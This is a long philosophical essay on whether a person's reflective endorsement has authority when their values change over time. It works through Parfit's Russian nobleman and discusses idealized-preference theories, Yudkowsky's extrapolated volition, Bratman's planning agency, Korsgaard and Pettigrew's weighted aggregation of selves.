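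The Russian's wife can use this reply. She can listen to both men and ask what each was in a position to know. She might find that at 25 her husband had never run an estate, and that at 50 he hasn't had an honest conversation with a peasant for years. She can also discount testimony that comes from attachment. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman who cannot imagine motherhood can still decide rationally by relying on others' testimony about its value. Harman discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist.

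Howard doubts that gladness is good evidence even in ordinary cases. If Harman had been choosing between her paper and an evening with an old friend, she might have been glad whichever she did. She then couldn't have used her gladness to judge which was better without also knowing how she would have felt about the alternative.

The larger problem with the reply is that if the Russian's two selves are witnesses, there must be something about his good for them to report. If what is good for him is simply whatever he endorses, they can report only their own endorsements, and his wife still has no way to choose between them. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* raises this problem for theories that define a person's good partly by what that person endorses. His wife needs some idea of his good that doesn't depend on which self she asks. Once she has one, she could in principle overrule him even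 when all his selves agree. Reflective endorsement was attractive largely because it seemed to spare helpers from making that kind of judgement.

### The deliberator's present

Another reply is that the circle in step 6 is real but doesn't matter, because anyone deciding what to do has to use the judgement they have now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an agent must treat her own judgement about how to act as authoritative, even if it is only a judgement that she should follow someone else's advice. Otherwise it would no longer be her own conclusion. The Russian at 50 can take his younger self seriously and even obey him, but he makes that decision at 50. He doesn't have to prove that he is entitled to judge from that age, because he can't judge from any other.

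This is true, but it tells the Russian only who must make the judgement, not whose preferences the judgement should take into account. Some philosophers hold that only present desires count. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) defends the view that people have reason to do something only if it helps to fulfil a desire they have now, and argues that this view can still make sense of prudence. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, partly sides with Parfit, accepting that reasons someone will have in future sometimes have authority in deliberation now. Both sides can agree that deliberation happens in the present.

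The choices that matter most here are also awkward to make from the present, because they transform the person who makes them. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit worried that to weigh the costs and benefits of such a decision, you would have to rely on your current mindset, which the decision will change (Oxford University Press blog, 2021).

His wife can't use this reply, because she can only judge from her own present standpoint, which gives her no reason to prefer his values at 50 to his values at 25.

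She might still argue that other people should respect what someone wants at the moment of acting. *Fickle Consent* (Dougherty, 2013) has a good test case. Alfred has long wanted an earring and has asked a friend to pierce his ear today, but this morning he loses his nerve and says no. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve at the crucial moment and regains it afterwards, so Alfred will later say that the piercing would have been fine. It would still be wrong to go ahead, even though Alfred favoured the piercing yesterday and will favour it again tomorrow.

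Dougherty finds it surprisingly hard to explain why present consent takes priority over earlier consent. The principle that people should govern their own lives doesn't explain it, because Alfred would also be governing his own life if his friend acted on the decision he made last week. Saying that the present Alfred speaks for the whole man only repeats what needs explaining. If each stage of Alfred were a separate being who could consent only for himself, nobody could have a tattoo that they would later regret or bind a later self with a promise. Dougherty concludes that the present takes priority because of a rule that lets people take back their consent. The rule makes everyone safer, because people learn from experience and sometimes agree to things foolishly. It is also easy to follow, since asking someone what they want now is simpler than establishing exactly what they agreed to last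 month.

A third party can follow that rule, but its authority comes from its good effects. The rule defers to the present slice because that is usually safest, which doesn't mean that the slice's values are better or more truly the person's own. Dougherty exempts binding contracts from the rule, where people often need to be able to commit themselves and there is a clear record of what they agreed. The Russian's legal document may well fall under that exemption, since he signed it precisely so that he could not change his mind.

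The rule applies only to people in a fit state to refuse, and philosophers disagree about who is. Dougherty describes Andy Egan's version of the Sirens, whose song leaves Odysseus calm and rational but temporarily makes him prefer to stay and listen. Dougherty thinks the sailors must untie him if he asks, and that refusing would in effect be kidnapping him. When Dougherty put the case to an audience at a philosophy conference in 2013, they voted 27 to 10 that the sailors could keep Odysseus tied up. The vote was an informal show of hands, but it suggests that many people stop deferring to a person's present preference when they distrust whatever caused it.

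### Does every justification stop somewhere?

In any subject, when someone defends one belief by citing another, a critic can ask for a defence of that one too, and so on without end. Hardly anyone concludes from this that all beliefs are unjustified. A defender of endorsement could likewise hold that a sane adult's considered judgement has authority by default until someone gives a specific reason to doubt it. On this view, step 4 is mistaken, because nothing has to *give* C authority first.

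This reply works well for the addict. If a stranger asked why anyone should trust the addict's wish to stay off the drug, but could give no reason to distrust it, a helper could reasonably ignore the question. Helpers can use the reply as easily as the people they help, and most probably do something like this already.

The Russian makes considered judgements in sound mind at both 25 and 50, and each is a specific reason to doubt the other. If both have authority by default, his wife still has to choose between them. The comparison with belief doesn't help her either. When two people disagree about whether it rained last night, one of them is wrong about a fact, and further evidence may show which. Unless there is a similar fact about what the Russian ought to value, more evidence may not settle the disagreement between his earlier and later selves.

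Appeals in a legal system can end because a law determines which court is the highest. The Russian at 25 and the Russian at 50 are like two courts of equal rank, with no such law to decide between them. His wife can still side with one of them if she has a reason beyond his approval of his own preferences. For example, she might side with him at 50 because he knows more by then about what happens to peasants who receive land. She would be relying on his knowledge rather than his age, so if he had known as much at 25, she would have had the same reason to side with him then.

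## Does idealizing the person who reflects solve the problem?

The Russian's wife could avoid choosing between her husband at 25 and her husband at 50 by asking what he would want if he knew everything relevant to the decision. If she would side with the older man because he knows more, she has the same reason to side with this imaginary man, who knows even more. Following such idealized preferences is the second main form of reflective endorsement.

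### What people would want if they knew more

The best argument for consulting idealized preferences comes from ordinary mistakes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage is doomed. Loeb (1995) imagines wanting to see a man hanged, then losing that desire on learning that he is the defense attorney, not the accused. In both cases the informed desire seems a better guide than the actual one.

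In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive, or result from, "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant available information to mind. Being told that cigarettes kill might not change a smoker's desire, but vividly picturing the illness again and again might extinguish it. Brandt meant the test to cover desires for things as ends as well as means, so undergoing the therapy could change what someone fundamentally wants.

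But an informed person's desires can be a bad guide for an uninformed one. If the Russian knew everything about land tenure, he wouldn't want to read a book on it, but his actual self may badly need to. Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an advisor. In the definition that Loeb quotes, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances. The informed Russian wants his actual self to read the book, even though he doesn't want to read it himself. Philosophers call this kind of theory an ideal-advisor theory.

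Such theories seem to make the date of endorsement irrelevant, because the facts about how each of the Russian's possible lives would go are the same whether he learns them at 25 or at 50. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes the underlying ideal as a "birds-eye point of view", a single standpoint that takes in every point of view a person would have in the different lives open to them. From there, the Russian would know both the young socialist's outlook and the landowner's, and would no longer be confined to either.

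### Which Russian should get the information?

Someone has to receive all this information, and in Railton's definition it is the person considering "his present situation". A wife applying this to her husband could start with him at 25 or at 50 and add everything he doesn't know at that age.

Suppose giving the land away would feed two hundred families somewhat better but leave the Russian's own children without an education. Once informed, he accepts both facts at either age. But at 25 he still cares more about the families and wants his actual self to sign, while at 50 he still cares more about the children and wants his actual self to revoke. His wife is therefore left with two conflicting answers. On Brandt's version, the answer may also depend on when he is informed, because Brandt tied the available information partly to the accepted science of the person's own day, which would have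 changed in twenty-five years.

It is consistent to think that two people could know everything and still want different things, and the same goes for one person at two ages. People can miss this because, as Norlin (1995) points out in a review of Rosati's paper, we readily equate having full information with seeing things the same way as everyone else who has it.

The date drops out only if the two informed men converge, at least on what to do with the estate. Convergence would require the following:

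1. Either the two men's disagreement comes entirely from ignorance, confusion or faulty reasoning, or learning the facts also changes what they care about, and brings them together from both starting points.
2. They reach the same answer whatever order they learn things in.
3. They accept the same method of idealization, or all the methods that either could reasonably accept give the same answer.
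4. The method improves their judgement and does not simply replace it. Brainwashing both men into socialism would make them agree too.

The fourth condition causes trouble because the Russian's change is in what he wants for its own sake. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, explains why using the example of a robot whose programmers wrote its goal in a particular place in its code. They can make the robot cleverer and better informed, then check whether the goal is still there. They also don't need to idealize the robot to find out what it values, because they can read the code. People have a mixture of conflicting wishes, habits and principles, with no one place where their values are written, and the purpose of idealizing them is to get a coherent set of values out of the mixture. So nobody can check the result against an original to see whether the process has kept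 the person's values or replaced them.

### The order in which he learns things

When experiences change what someone cares about, the result may depend on the order in which they happen. By contrast, an ideal reasoner who updates on two pieces of evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, ends with the same probability whichever piece comes first.

In a simple invented model, let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the Russian gives to the peasants' claim compared with his family's. He gives the land away if *w* is above 0.5. A winter in a starving village moves *w* halfway to 1, and a year bringing up his children on the estate moves it halfway to 0. Before any idealization, *w* is 0.9 when he is 25 and 0.1 when he is 50. Full information requires that he know what both experiences are like, so the idealization puts him through both.

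| Starting point | Village, then estate | Estate, then village |
|---|---|---|
| Age 25 (*w* = 0.9) | 0.95, then 0.475: keep the land | 0.45, then 0.725: give it away |
| Age 50 (*w* = 0.1) | 0.55, then 0.275: keep the land | 0.05, then 0.525: give it away |

The two ages now agree, whichever order they follow. But they agree to keep the land if the village comes first, and to give it away if the estate comes first. Repeating the experiences doesn't help. Each experience halves the distance between the two men, so they soon become almost indistinguishable. But *w* keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds for as long as the process continues, so whoever chooses when to stop also decides what happens to the estate.

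The model leaves out the fact that real people can often keep an earlier experience in mind while having a later one, but there is still reason to expect order to matter outside the model. Carlsmith observes that people often form their values by accident, through whom they happened to meet and what they read first, and he thinks such effects might persist under idealization. He also imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, even though it contains no false statements or logical errors. The altruist now thinks the novel would corrupt him, but if he reads it, he will think it showed him something true about life. A full-information theorist has to say whether the altruist's idealized self has read the novel, and the facts about the novel do not settle that.

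Sobel describes a careful way to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The tester has them cleanse their palate between flavours, and varies the order in case traces of toothpaste spoil the first one. This works because the taster has a normal palate to return to. To do the same for the Russian, the tester would have to restore his original outlook after the winter in the village, and would need to know whether that was his outlook at 25 or at 50.

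### Can one adviser know every life?

So far the informed Russian has only had to learn about two experiences. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the idea of an adviser who understands all of a person's possible lives well enough to rank them is unworkable. Hearing reports of each life may not be enough, because a report may leave out what the life is like to live, which is much of what the adviser needs to know.

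On the *serial* model, the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, so memories of the earlier lives change what the later ones are like. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already experienced several possible first kisses can't experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anybody. Similarly, if the Russian first lives the life in which he gives away his land and then the life in which he keeps it, he lives the second as a landowner who remembers having been poor and admired. He therefore won't find out what it would have been like to keep the land all along. The order of the lives matters too, for the reasons in the table.

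In the *amnesia* model, the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, so each life is as it would really have been. But he then has to compare the lives, and it isn't clear who is comparing. The recovered memories include the socialist's contempt for landowners and the landowner's amusement at socialists, each of which felt obviously right at the time. If the adviser sides with one of them, he may have made a judgement, or he may only be showing the effect of recovering so many lives at once. If he judges from a settled character of his own, that character came from somewhere, perhaps from the man he was before the first life began, and so from a particular age.

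Rosati reached a similar conclusion from an argument about character. As Norlin summarizes it, choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Ordinary people must already be a certain kind of person to fully appreciate one of those lives. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that he had no personality on which to base a preference.

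She also doubted that people would have reason to listen to such an adviser. Someone who freely points out her friends' faults can't fully grasp their discomfort without empathy, so her adviser must have empathy. If she has none herself, she may not care what the adviser wants. Norlin compared this person to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would like her to order a chocolate pie.

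Norlin is not convinced that Rosati has shown a fully informed adviser to be impossible rather than very hard to imagine. He also thinks both her objections apply only to *full* information. A theorist could ask what a person would want if she knew all that she is capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept that. Limiting the information in this way makes the adviser easier to believe in, and it may well rescue informed preferences as a theory of what is good for someone. But it also makes the date matter more, because what the Russian is capable of knowing depends on his age. At 25 he can't yet know what it is like to have grown children, and by 50 he may no longer be able to recover what it was like to be a student with nothing to lose.

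Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify people with their current motivations and so can't help someone whose ideals conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu replies, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that a person's ideals are among their motivations. That seems right, and it means that idealizing the Russian at 25 would include his ideal of staying a socialist, while idealizing him at 50 would include whatever ideals he has then.

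### Experiences that change the person who has them

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a related difficulty for people making actual choices. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and they could not have learned this any other way, and personally transformative if it changes what they fundamentally care about. Becoming a parent may be both. Paul argues that someone can't rationally decide whether to have a child in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking which she prefers, because she can't yet imagine what being a parent would be like and her preferences may change if she becomes one. Paul suggests that she could choose instead based on whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become.

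Idealization may not solve Paul's problem, because supplying the missing knowledge may also change the person's preferences. If the Russian can learn what it is like to be a settled landowner only by becoming one, or by having something done to his brain with the same effect, he may acquire a landowner's preferences along with the knowledge. The informed man of 25 would then know more than the actual man of 25 partly because he was no longer much like him. In such cases, full information isn't neutral between the two ages, although it was supposed to be.

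Critics of Paul have offered several ways to make such choices rationally. Harman appeals to other people's testimony. Pettigrew treats the problem as ordinary uncertainty, in which the woman can assign probabilities to how much she might value parenthood and calculate an expected value. Both replies show how someone can decide without having had the experience. Neither helps the Russian decide whose scale to use when, at 25, he already knows that he will value the estate when he is 50, and despises himself for it.

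Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* instead describes how people work gradually towards values they do not yet have. According to a summary by the blogger thiagovscoelho (2023), she distinguishes this from ambition, which pursues rewards such as money and status without seeking new values. Her example is Alcibiades in Plato's *Symposium*, a young Athenian torn between honour and power on one side and Socrates' wisdom on the other, unable to fully embrace either. An aspirant already regards his grasp of some value as inadequate, so he has a reason of his own to defer to the person he is trying to become. That reason would apply to the Russian if he had spent his twenties trying to appreciate his family's way of life, but he spent them trying not to.

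### Why idealize at all?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what justifies replacing actual preferences with idealized ones. Sobel sets out Enoch's argument at length. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to put fresh batteries in their watch, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and new batteries would be pointless. Theorists such as Brandt and Railton think a person's informed desires make things good for them, rather than detecting what is already good. So, Enoch argued, they can't justify giving the person more information by saying it makes the desires more accurate. Giving authority to actual desires would suit their outlook better, but it leads to obviously wrong answers, as with the doomed marriage. He suspected that they idealize to avoid those answers.

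Sobel replied that the information can be accurate about what the option would be like. He borrowed the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's idea of a "perfect forecast", emotional as well as intellectual, of having what one desires. A desire based on a false picture of a marriage is not really a desire for that marriage as it would be. Correcting the picture directs the desire more truly at the marriage itself, without presupposing any fact about which marriage is best. Sobel added that someone who wanted to rig a theory to give the answers they already believed would be unlikely to choose one whose answers are so difficult to find out.

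Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He had already conceded in 2005 that his objection did not apply to theorists who openly aim to revise our ordinary idea of value. Dorsey has since argued that both sides went wrong by overlooking that idealization can serve very different purposes within a theory.

Sobel's reply is a good answer to Enoch's question, but it doesn't help the Russian's wife choose between her husband's earlier and later preferences. The young man can foresee perfectly how pleasant his evenings on the terrace will be at 50, and that he will enjoy them without guilt, and be all the more determined to prevent them. At 50, he can have an equally perfect forecast of the life he is refusing. Each desire is then for its object as it actually is.

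Enoch's natural justification would apply, however, if there were a fact about what the Russian ought to do with the land, independent of what he wants at any age. Idealizing either man could then make him better at detecting that fact, and two men who were both good at detecting it should agree. But his endorsement would again be only evidence, as it was when his wife treated his two selves as witnesses.

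A more cautious theory, which Sobel attributes to Donald Hubin, leaves people's intrinsic desires as they are and uses information only to find the best means of satisfying them. It therefore doesn't need to determine which changes in those desires count as improvements. But if the young Russian and his older self have different intrinsic desires, information can't bring them to agree, because under this theory it doesn't change those desires.

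### Asking people how they want to be extrapolated

If the choice of procedure affects the result, perhaps the person whose preferences are in question should choose the procedure. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) includes this idea in a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should be designed to do. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The proposal also has to combine the wishes of billions of people, but the part about extrapolating each person's wishes is relevant to a single person's life.

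Yudkowsky explains the idea with a character called Fred. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense he wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred simply hates Steve, though he believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of what Fred wants. His approach combines Frankfurt's idea with full information.

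Yudkowsky adds that our wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". He explains that the process should count only the desires Fred would want it to count, so the AI would ask whether Fred wants a given desire included before working out what he wants.

The regress of times comes back in that clause, because the AI has to choose which version of Fred to consult. If it consults Fred as he is now, his present attitudes control the procedure that is supposed to correct them. If it consults an extrapolated Fred, it must already have extrapolated him in some way, and the question is then whether he would have wanted to be extrapolated in *that* way. The Russian at 25 would want the process to leave out any desire that comes from owning things for a long time, while at 50 he would want it to leave out any desire that comes from never having been responsible for anyone. Either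 version of the process would produce a man who approved of it.

Yudkowsky recognized that the process has to start somewhere, since "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He proposed that programmers write a first version that is merely good enough, which could then work out what procedure people would prefer and replace itself with that. He allowed that different starting versions might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, but this did not trouble him much as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. That attitude is reasonable when the choice is among several good futures, but the estate can go only to the peasants or to the family, and at each age the Russian thinks one of these outcomes is a betrayal.

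(The proposal was provisional. Yudkowsky said in the document itself that parts of it were already obsolete, two days after he had written them.)

His advice to human helpers is more modest. He calls the gap between a person's decision and their extrapolated wish its *distance*, and measures it by how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are. He thinks friends should go only as far as the person would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating each other and too fond of interfering for others' "own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision. Under this rule, the Russian's wife could point out to him at 50 anything he had overlooked, but she couldn't overrule him on behalf of a wiser version of himself that he did not recognize. The rule favours the present man only because she would probably make mistakes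 if she tried to work out what the wiser one would want.

### What is left for the actual person to decide

Carlsmith considers letting people choose their own idealization, guided by either their actual attitudes or their idealized ones, and rejects each as a complete answer. People's actual attitudes to idealization conflict with one another and can be mistaken. For example, someone might happily choose a procedure that locked in their present errors before they had learned much. Their idealized attitudes are no better, since almost any procedure can produce someone who approves of it. Someone brainwashed into making paperclips could sincerely describe the brainwashing as seeing the light.

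The problem remains even if the reflection is supervised. Suppose that what is valuable for Carlsmith is whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking every step. He can always ask why not use a hundred copies, or a second set of checkers to check the first. In practice, people would stop when the answer seemed good enough, but the theory he is examining holds that the procedure's output *makes* things valuable, so stopping early might mean stopping at a mistake.

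Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are advisers, and that people have to decide for themselves how far to trust them. "You have to actively create yourself," as the summary of his essay puts it, "often in the here and now." He mentions a friend who was distressed at the thought that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he can decide what to do about it. People who are unsure of their values may have good reason to defer heavily to a better-informed self, while those with firm convictions may have more to lose by deferring.

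This fits how people ordinarily use the idea of a wiser self, and it explains why the search for one correct idealization keeps running into choices that the facts don't settle. But it only answers the question for the person whose values are at issue. The Russian can decide at 50 which of his possible selves to listen to, and he made the opposite decision at 25. His wife can't decide for him who to be, and Carlsmith's conclusion doesn't help her choose which of his decisions to respect.

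The Russian's wife can still learn something from his idealized younger and older selves where they agree. Carlsmith thinks that even if a person's possible idealized selves diverge widely, hardly any of them will want to spend their lives eating bricks, so doing so would be a mistake for that person. If the Russian wanted to stake the estate on a game of cards at 50, his wife could refuse, knowing that he would have objected at 25 and would object at 50 if he were better informed. Refusing him is much harder when he wants the land for his children, because his idealized selves may disagree about that.

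## Can a whole life have an authority that no single moment has?

The Russian's wife has been looking for one version of her husband, real or imagined, whose judgement she could follow. Every version judged from a particular age, or started from one, so the man at another age could object. Some philosophers look for that authority in how a person's earlier and later selves fit together into one life. If they are right, she could ask what his life as a whole supports, and wouldn't have to show that 50 is a better age than 25 for deciding about land.

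### Policies that link one year to the next

Michael Bratman's *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from three facts about adults. We reflect on our motives, we make plans and policies, and we think of ourselves as lasting long enough to begin, develop and finish a project. Bratman uses our planning to explain how some of our motives represent where we stand when others don't.

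Unlike a desire, a plan settles what to do. Once a student has decided to take a law degree, she stops asking whether to take one and starts asking how to pay for it, and she turns down jobs that would clash with her lectures. Policies are plans for general kinds of situations, and the ones that matter most to Bratman settle which of a person's desires will count as reasons when that person decides what to do. The Russian at 25 might have had a policy of ignoring his own comfort whenever he thought about the estate. He could still like comfort, but he wouldn't treat it as a reason to keep the land.

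Watson asked Frankfurt why a desire should have special authority just because it is about another desire. Bratman's answer appeals to the role of policies in making someone the same person over time. In the tradition that began with John Locke, a person persists through psychological ties between earlier and later times, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention. Policies create many of these ties because they lead someone to treat a consideration the same way this year and next. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that intentions are central to this persistence, so when they control a desire, it makes sense to say that the person controls it. The review adds that not every intention qualifies, since people form some through weakness of will and feel alienated from the results. Bratman also requires the person to be satisfied with the policy, in roughly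 Frankfurt's sense.

This account fits Alice's case, because her standing request not to be given unhealthy food expresses something like a policy. The policy connects what she does in the morning with what she does in the evening and lets her look after her health for years, whereas a craving that lasts an hour connects hardly any of her actions. The assistant can side with the policy without claiming that she judges better in the morning.

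In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) thinks that to govern a whole stretch of her life, a person must govern herself at each relevant time, and her plans must connect those times. Odysseus, tied to the mast, manages himself successfully over time, but he doesn't govern himself while the Sirens are singing. The same seems true of the Russian. If his legal document works as he intended, it does so by blocking what he decides when he is older, so his wife can't defend her refusal by saying that he is governing his own life through her.

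Bratman's main example is a young man described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man can't compare the values behind these options. Suppose he decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each time he acts on a value he holds, so each time he governs himself. But by switching he breaks the connection between his earlier plan and his later action, and Bratman thinks this makes the young man's life over that period less self-governed than if he had stayed.

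To explain why the connection between different times should matter, Bratman first considers the answer that connecting them is simply what plans are for. He concedes that this isn't conclusive, because plans might serve that purpose only as long as the person thinks there are strong reasons to continue. He then compares someone who carries out a plan with a group of people who act together. People who paint a house together intend to do it partly through each other's intentions, and they fit their detailed plans to one another. Someone who prepares in the morning for an evening interview relates to her evening self in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect, since her evening self can't influence her morning self, but Bratman notes that later generations of cathedral builders can't influence earlier ones either. He rejects the idea that earlier and later selves make a bargain, because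 the earlier self won't be around to respond if the later one breaks it.

The hard case for Bratman is someone who abandons a policy, and he approaches it through temptation. In the morning you resolve to have only one drink at tonight's party, but at the party you come to think that several would be better. If you keep to one, you act against your present judgement, and if you drink more, you break with your plan. Neither looks like a clear case of governing yourself over time. Bratman suggests that people who govern themselves over time also care about doing so. If you care enough, that concern changes your standpoint at the party, and you can keep to one drink without acting against that standpoint. Sometimes, though, other concerns outweigh it. Someone who decisively rejects an earlier plan loses some self-governance over time but may still be governing himself at that moment.

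So the morning's resolution has authority in the evening only because the person in the evening cares about continuity. The Russian at 50 may care about it too. If he finds the claims of the peasants and of his children too different to compare, Bratman's theory gives him a reason to leave the document alone. But if he has wholeheartedly replaced his old policy with one that puts his children first, the new policy connects him at 50 with himself at 60, just as the old one connected him at 25 with himself at 35. Bratman can explain what the Russian has lost by changing, but not which of the two policies his wife should act on. His theory therefore answers the regress of times only while a policy lasts, and when the policy changes, the regress returns as a choice between policies.

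The slight preference for continuity also depends on which policy came first. If the Russian had grown up a convinced landowner and become a socialist at 50, the same preference would have given him a reason to keep the estate.

*Perpetual Openness* (Evanston, 2023) makes a related criticism. It distinguishes between governing one's actions from the self one already has and deciding what that self will be. Evanston surveys the main theories of autonomy, including Bratman's, and concludes that none explains how people could do the second. The Russian's problem is of this second kind, because his two policies belong to different ideas of who he should be.

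### One life to lead

Bratman starts with two separate Russians and looks for ties between them. Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) gives a reason to doubt that they were ever separate judges. She grants Parfit, for the sake of argument, that no deep metaphysical fact makes you identical with the person who will have your body later. She then asks what makes you one person even now, when you have many conflicting desires. Part of her answer is that you have only one body to act with. If the two halves of your brain disagreed and sent contrary orders to your limbs, neither would get anything done, so they would have to reach some agreement. The other part is that when you deliberate, you choose between your desires on some principle that you regard as your own, rather than waiting to see which desire wins.

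Korsgaard extends this to a whole life. Most of what people care about takes time, including friendships, careers and raising a family. "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," she writes, not the other way round. She also thinks it is a mistake to ask why your present self should cooperate with your future selves, because the question assumes that your present self has reasons independent of theirs. A medical student has reason to learn anatomy tonight because she identifies with the doctor she is going to be. Without that identification, she would no longer be the person who has that reason. Korsgaard concludes that the idea of a "merely present self" has no clear content when we think of people as agents.

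If so, the regress of times starts from a false picture, in which a person has a complete set of reasons at each moment and then seeks permission to impose them on his other moments. This is a serious challenge, because the young Russian's socialism was also about his later life, since at 25 he wanted to become the man who gave the land away.

Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, replies that projects and friendships take time but needn't take a lifetime. A rewarding project can last a few weeks, and a change of personality can end a friendship. Korsgaard's argument therefore shows that a person has some unity for as long as a project runs, which Parfit can accept. Anomaly adds that even if successive selves shared a body, a later one would have no reason to carry out an earlier one's plans when they went against its own interests. On this view, socialism may unify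 the Russian's life from 20 to 40, and being a landowner may unify it from 40 to 70, but neither unifies his whole life.

Korsgaard compares persons with states. A nation, as she uses the word, is a people with a common history, and it becomes a state only when it adopts a way of settling conflicts and making decisions. A person has to do the same with their desires. But this doesn't give the Russian the law he lacked, which would rank one court above another, because he has changed his way of making decisions as well as the decisions themselves. At 25 his principle was that nobody should decide anything on the ground that he owns it, and at 50 it is that a man must provide for those who depend on him. Similarly, knowing that every country needs a single government wouldn't help a foreign government choose between a new regime and the exiled leaders of the old one when both claim to speak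 for the country.

Korsgaard is right that the Russian has to be a single agent of some kind, since only one thing can be done with the estate. But his wife cannot tell from Korsgaard's argument which principle should unite him. The argument moves the regress to the choice of a principle, much as Bratman's theory moved it to the choice of a policy.

### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew accepts that there are several selves with different values, and gives each of them a share in the decision. He considers letting people's higher-order preferences decide between their first-order ones, and rejects the idea because it would give the higher-order preferences a veto. His own rule, which he calls the Aggregate Utility Solution, adds up how much each self values an option, after multiplying by that self's weight:

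V(a) = α₁U₁(a) + α₂U₂(a) + … + αₙUₙ(a)

U₁(a) measures how much the self at the first time values the outcome of option *a*, and α₁ is that self's weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The person should choose the option with the highest V. If the outcomes are uncertain, the person averages over them, using their present beliefs about how likely each one is. Past and future beliefs get no weight of their own. Pettigrew argues that all the selves want their beliefs to be true, and the present self is already doing its best to have true beliefs. An earlier self could fairly complain if a decision ignored its values, but not if it ignored its out-of-date beliefs.

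Here is a simplified version of the Russian's case with invented numbers. He has just two selves, and their values don't depend on which option he takes.

| | Value at 25 | Value at 50 | V with weights 0.75 (at 25) and 0.25 (at 50) | V with weights 0.25 (at 25) and 0.75 (at 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the land away | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Keep the land | 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Giving the land away wins by 8 to 2 if the young man gets more weight, and keeping it wins by 6 to 4 if the older man does. The result changes when the young man's weight passes three eighths.

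Equal weights favour giving the land away, by 6 to 4, but this assumes that the two men's numbers are on the same scale. If the older man's feelings are really twice as strong as the table suggests, his values become 4 and 16, and equal weights favour keeping the land, by 8 to 7. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to the worry that nobody can compare how strongly different selves value things. This is a particular problem for a helper, who has to guess the strength of both selves' values.

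The rule also departs from endorsement in ways that can seem odd. Pettigrew imagines a laboratory canteen with two menus. One gives you lemon sorbet and a pill that makes you love sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. The other gives you the ice cream and a pill that makes you hate sorbet and hate the ice cream slightly less. You will prefer the ice cream to the sorbet whichever menu you choose, yet the sorbet menu is obviously the sensible choice. The rule also selects that menu, because it counts how much you will value what you get, not whether you would rather have had something else. For the same reason, Pettigrew thinks "I'll be glad I did it" is bad reasoning even in the everyday cases where Harman accepts it.

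More worryingly, the rule can reject an option that every self prefers. Pettigrew illustrates the problem with two people, Maura and Noni, deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home, which they both value at 0. Maura would value a biography of the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, and she is 75 per cent sure it is a biography. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75 per cent sure it is a drama. Each gives the outing an expected value of 1, so both want to go. But if they average their values for each kind of film, they get −1 either way and stay at home. Pettigrew shows that his rule can do something similar to the successive selves of a man deciding whether to adopt a child, although he argues that the problem can be solved. When a person's slices all agree, as the addict's did, reflective endorsement at least gives the answer they agree on.

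### Who sets the weights?

The weights the Russian gives his earlier and later selves determine what happens to the estate, so the authority his wife was looking for must lie in those weights. Pettigrew finds almost no rules of rationality for setting them, and thinks the few constraints that exist are more moral in character. Instead, he offers considerations that people might reflect on, all of which develop Parfit's idea that we have reason to care more about the selves to whom we are more closely connected. Two selves may be connected because one benefits from the other's sacrifices, or because they share memories, beliefs, experiences or values. Pettigrew says the shared values must be relevant to the decision, so a lifelong love of the same operas would make no difference to what the Russian does with the estate.

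These are connections with the self who is deciding, whom Pettigrew compares to a company's chief executive. At 25 the Russian is closest to his young self and might reasonably use the weights 0.75 and 0.25. At 50 he might just as reasonably use 0.25 and 0.75. The last two columns of the table could therefore describe one man who follows Pettigrew's advice at both ages, first giving the land away and then wanting it back.

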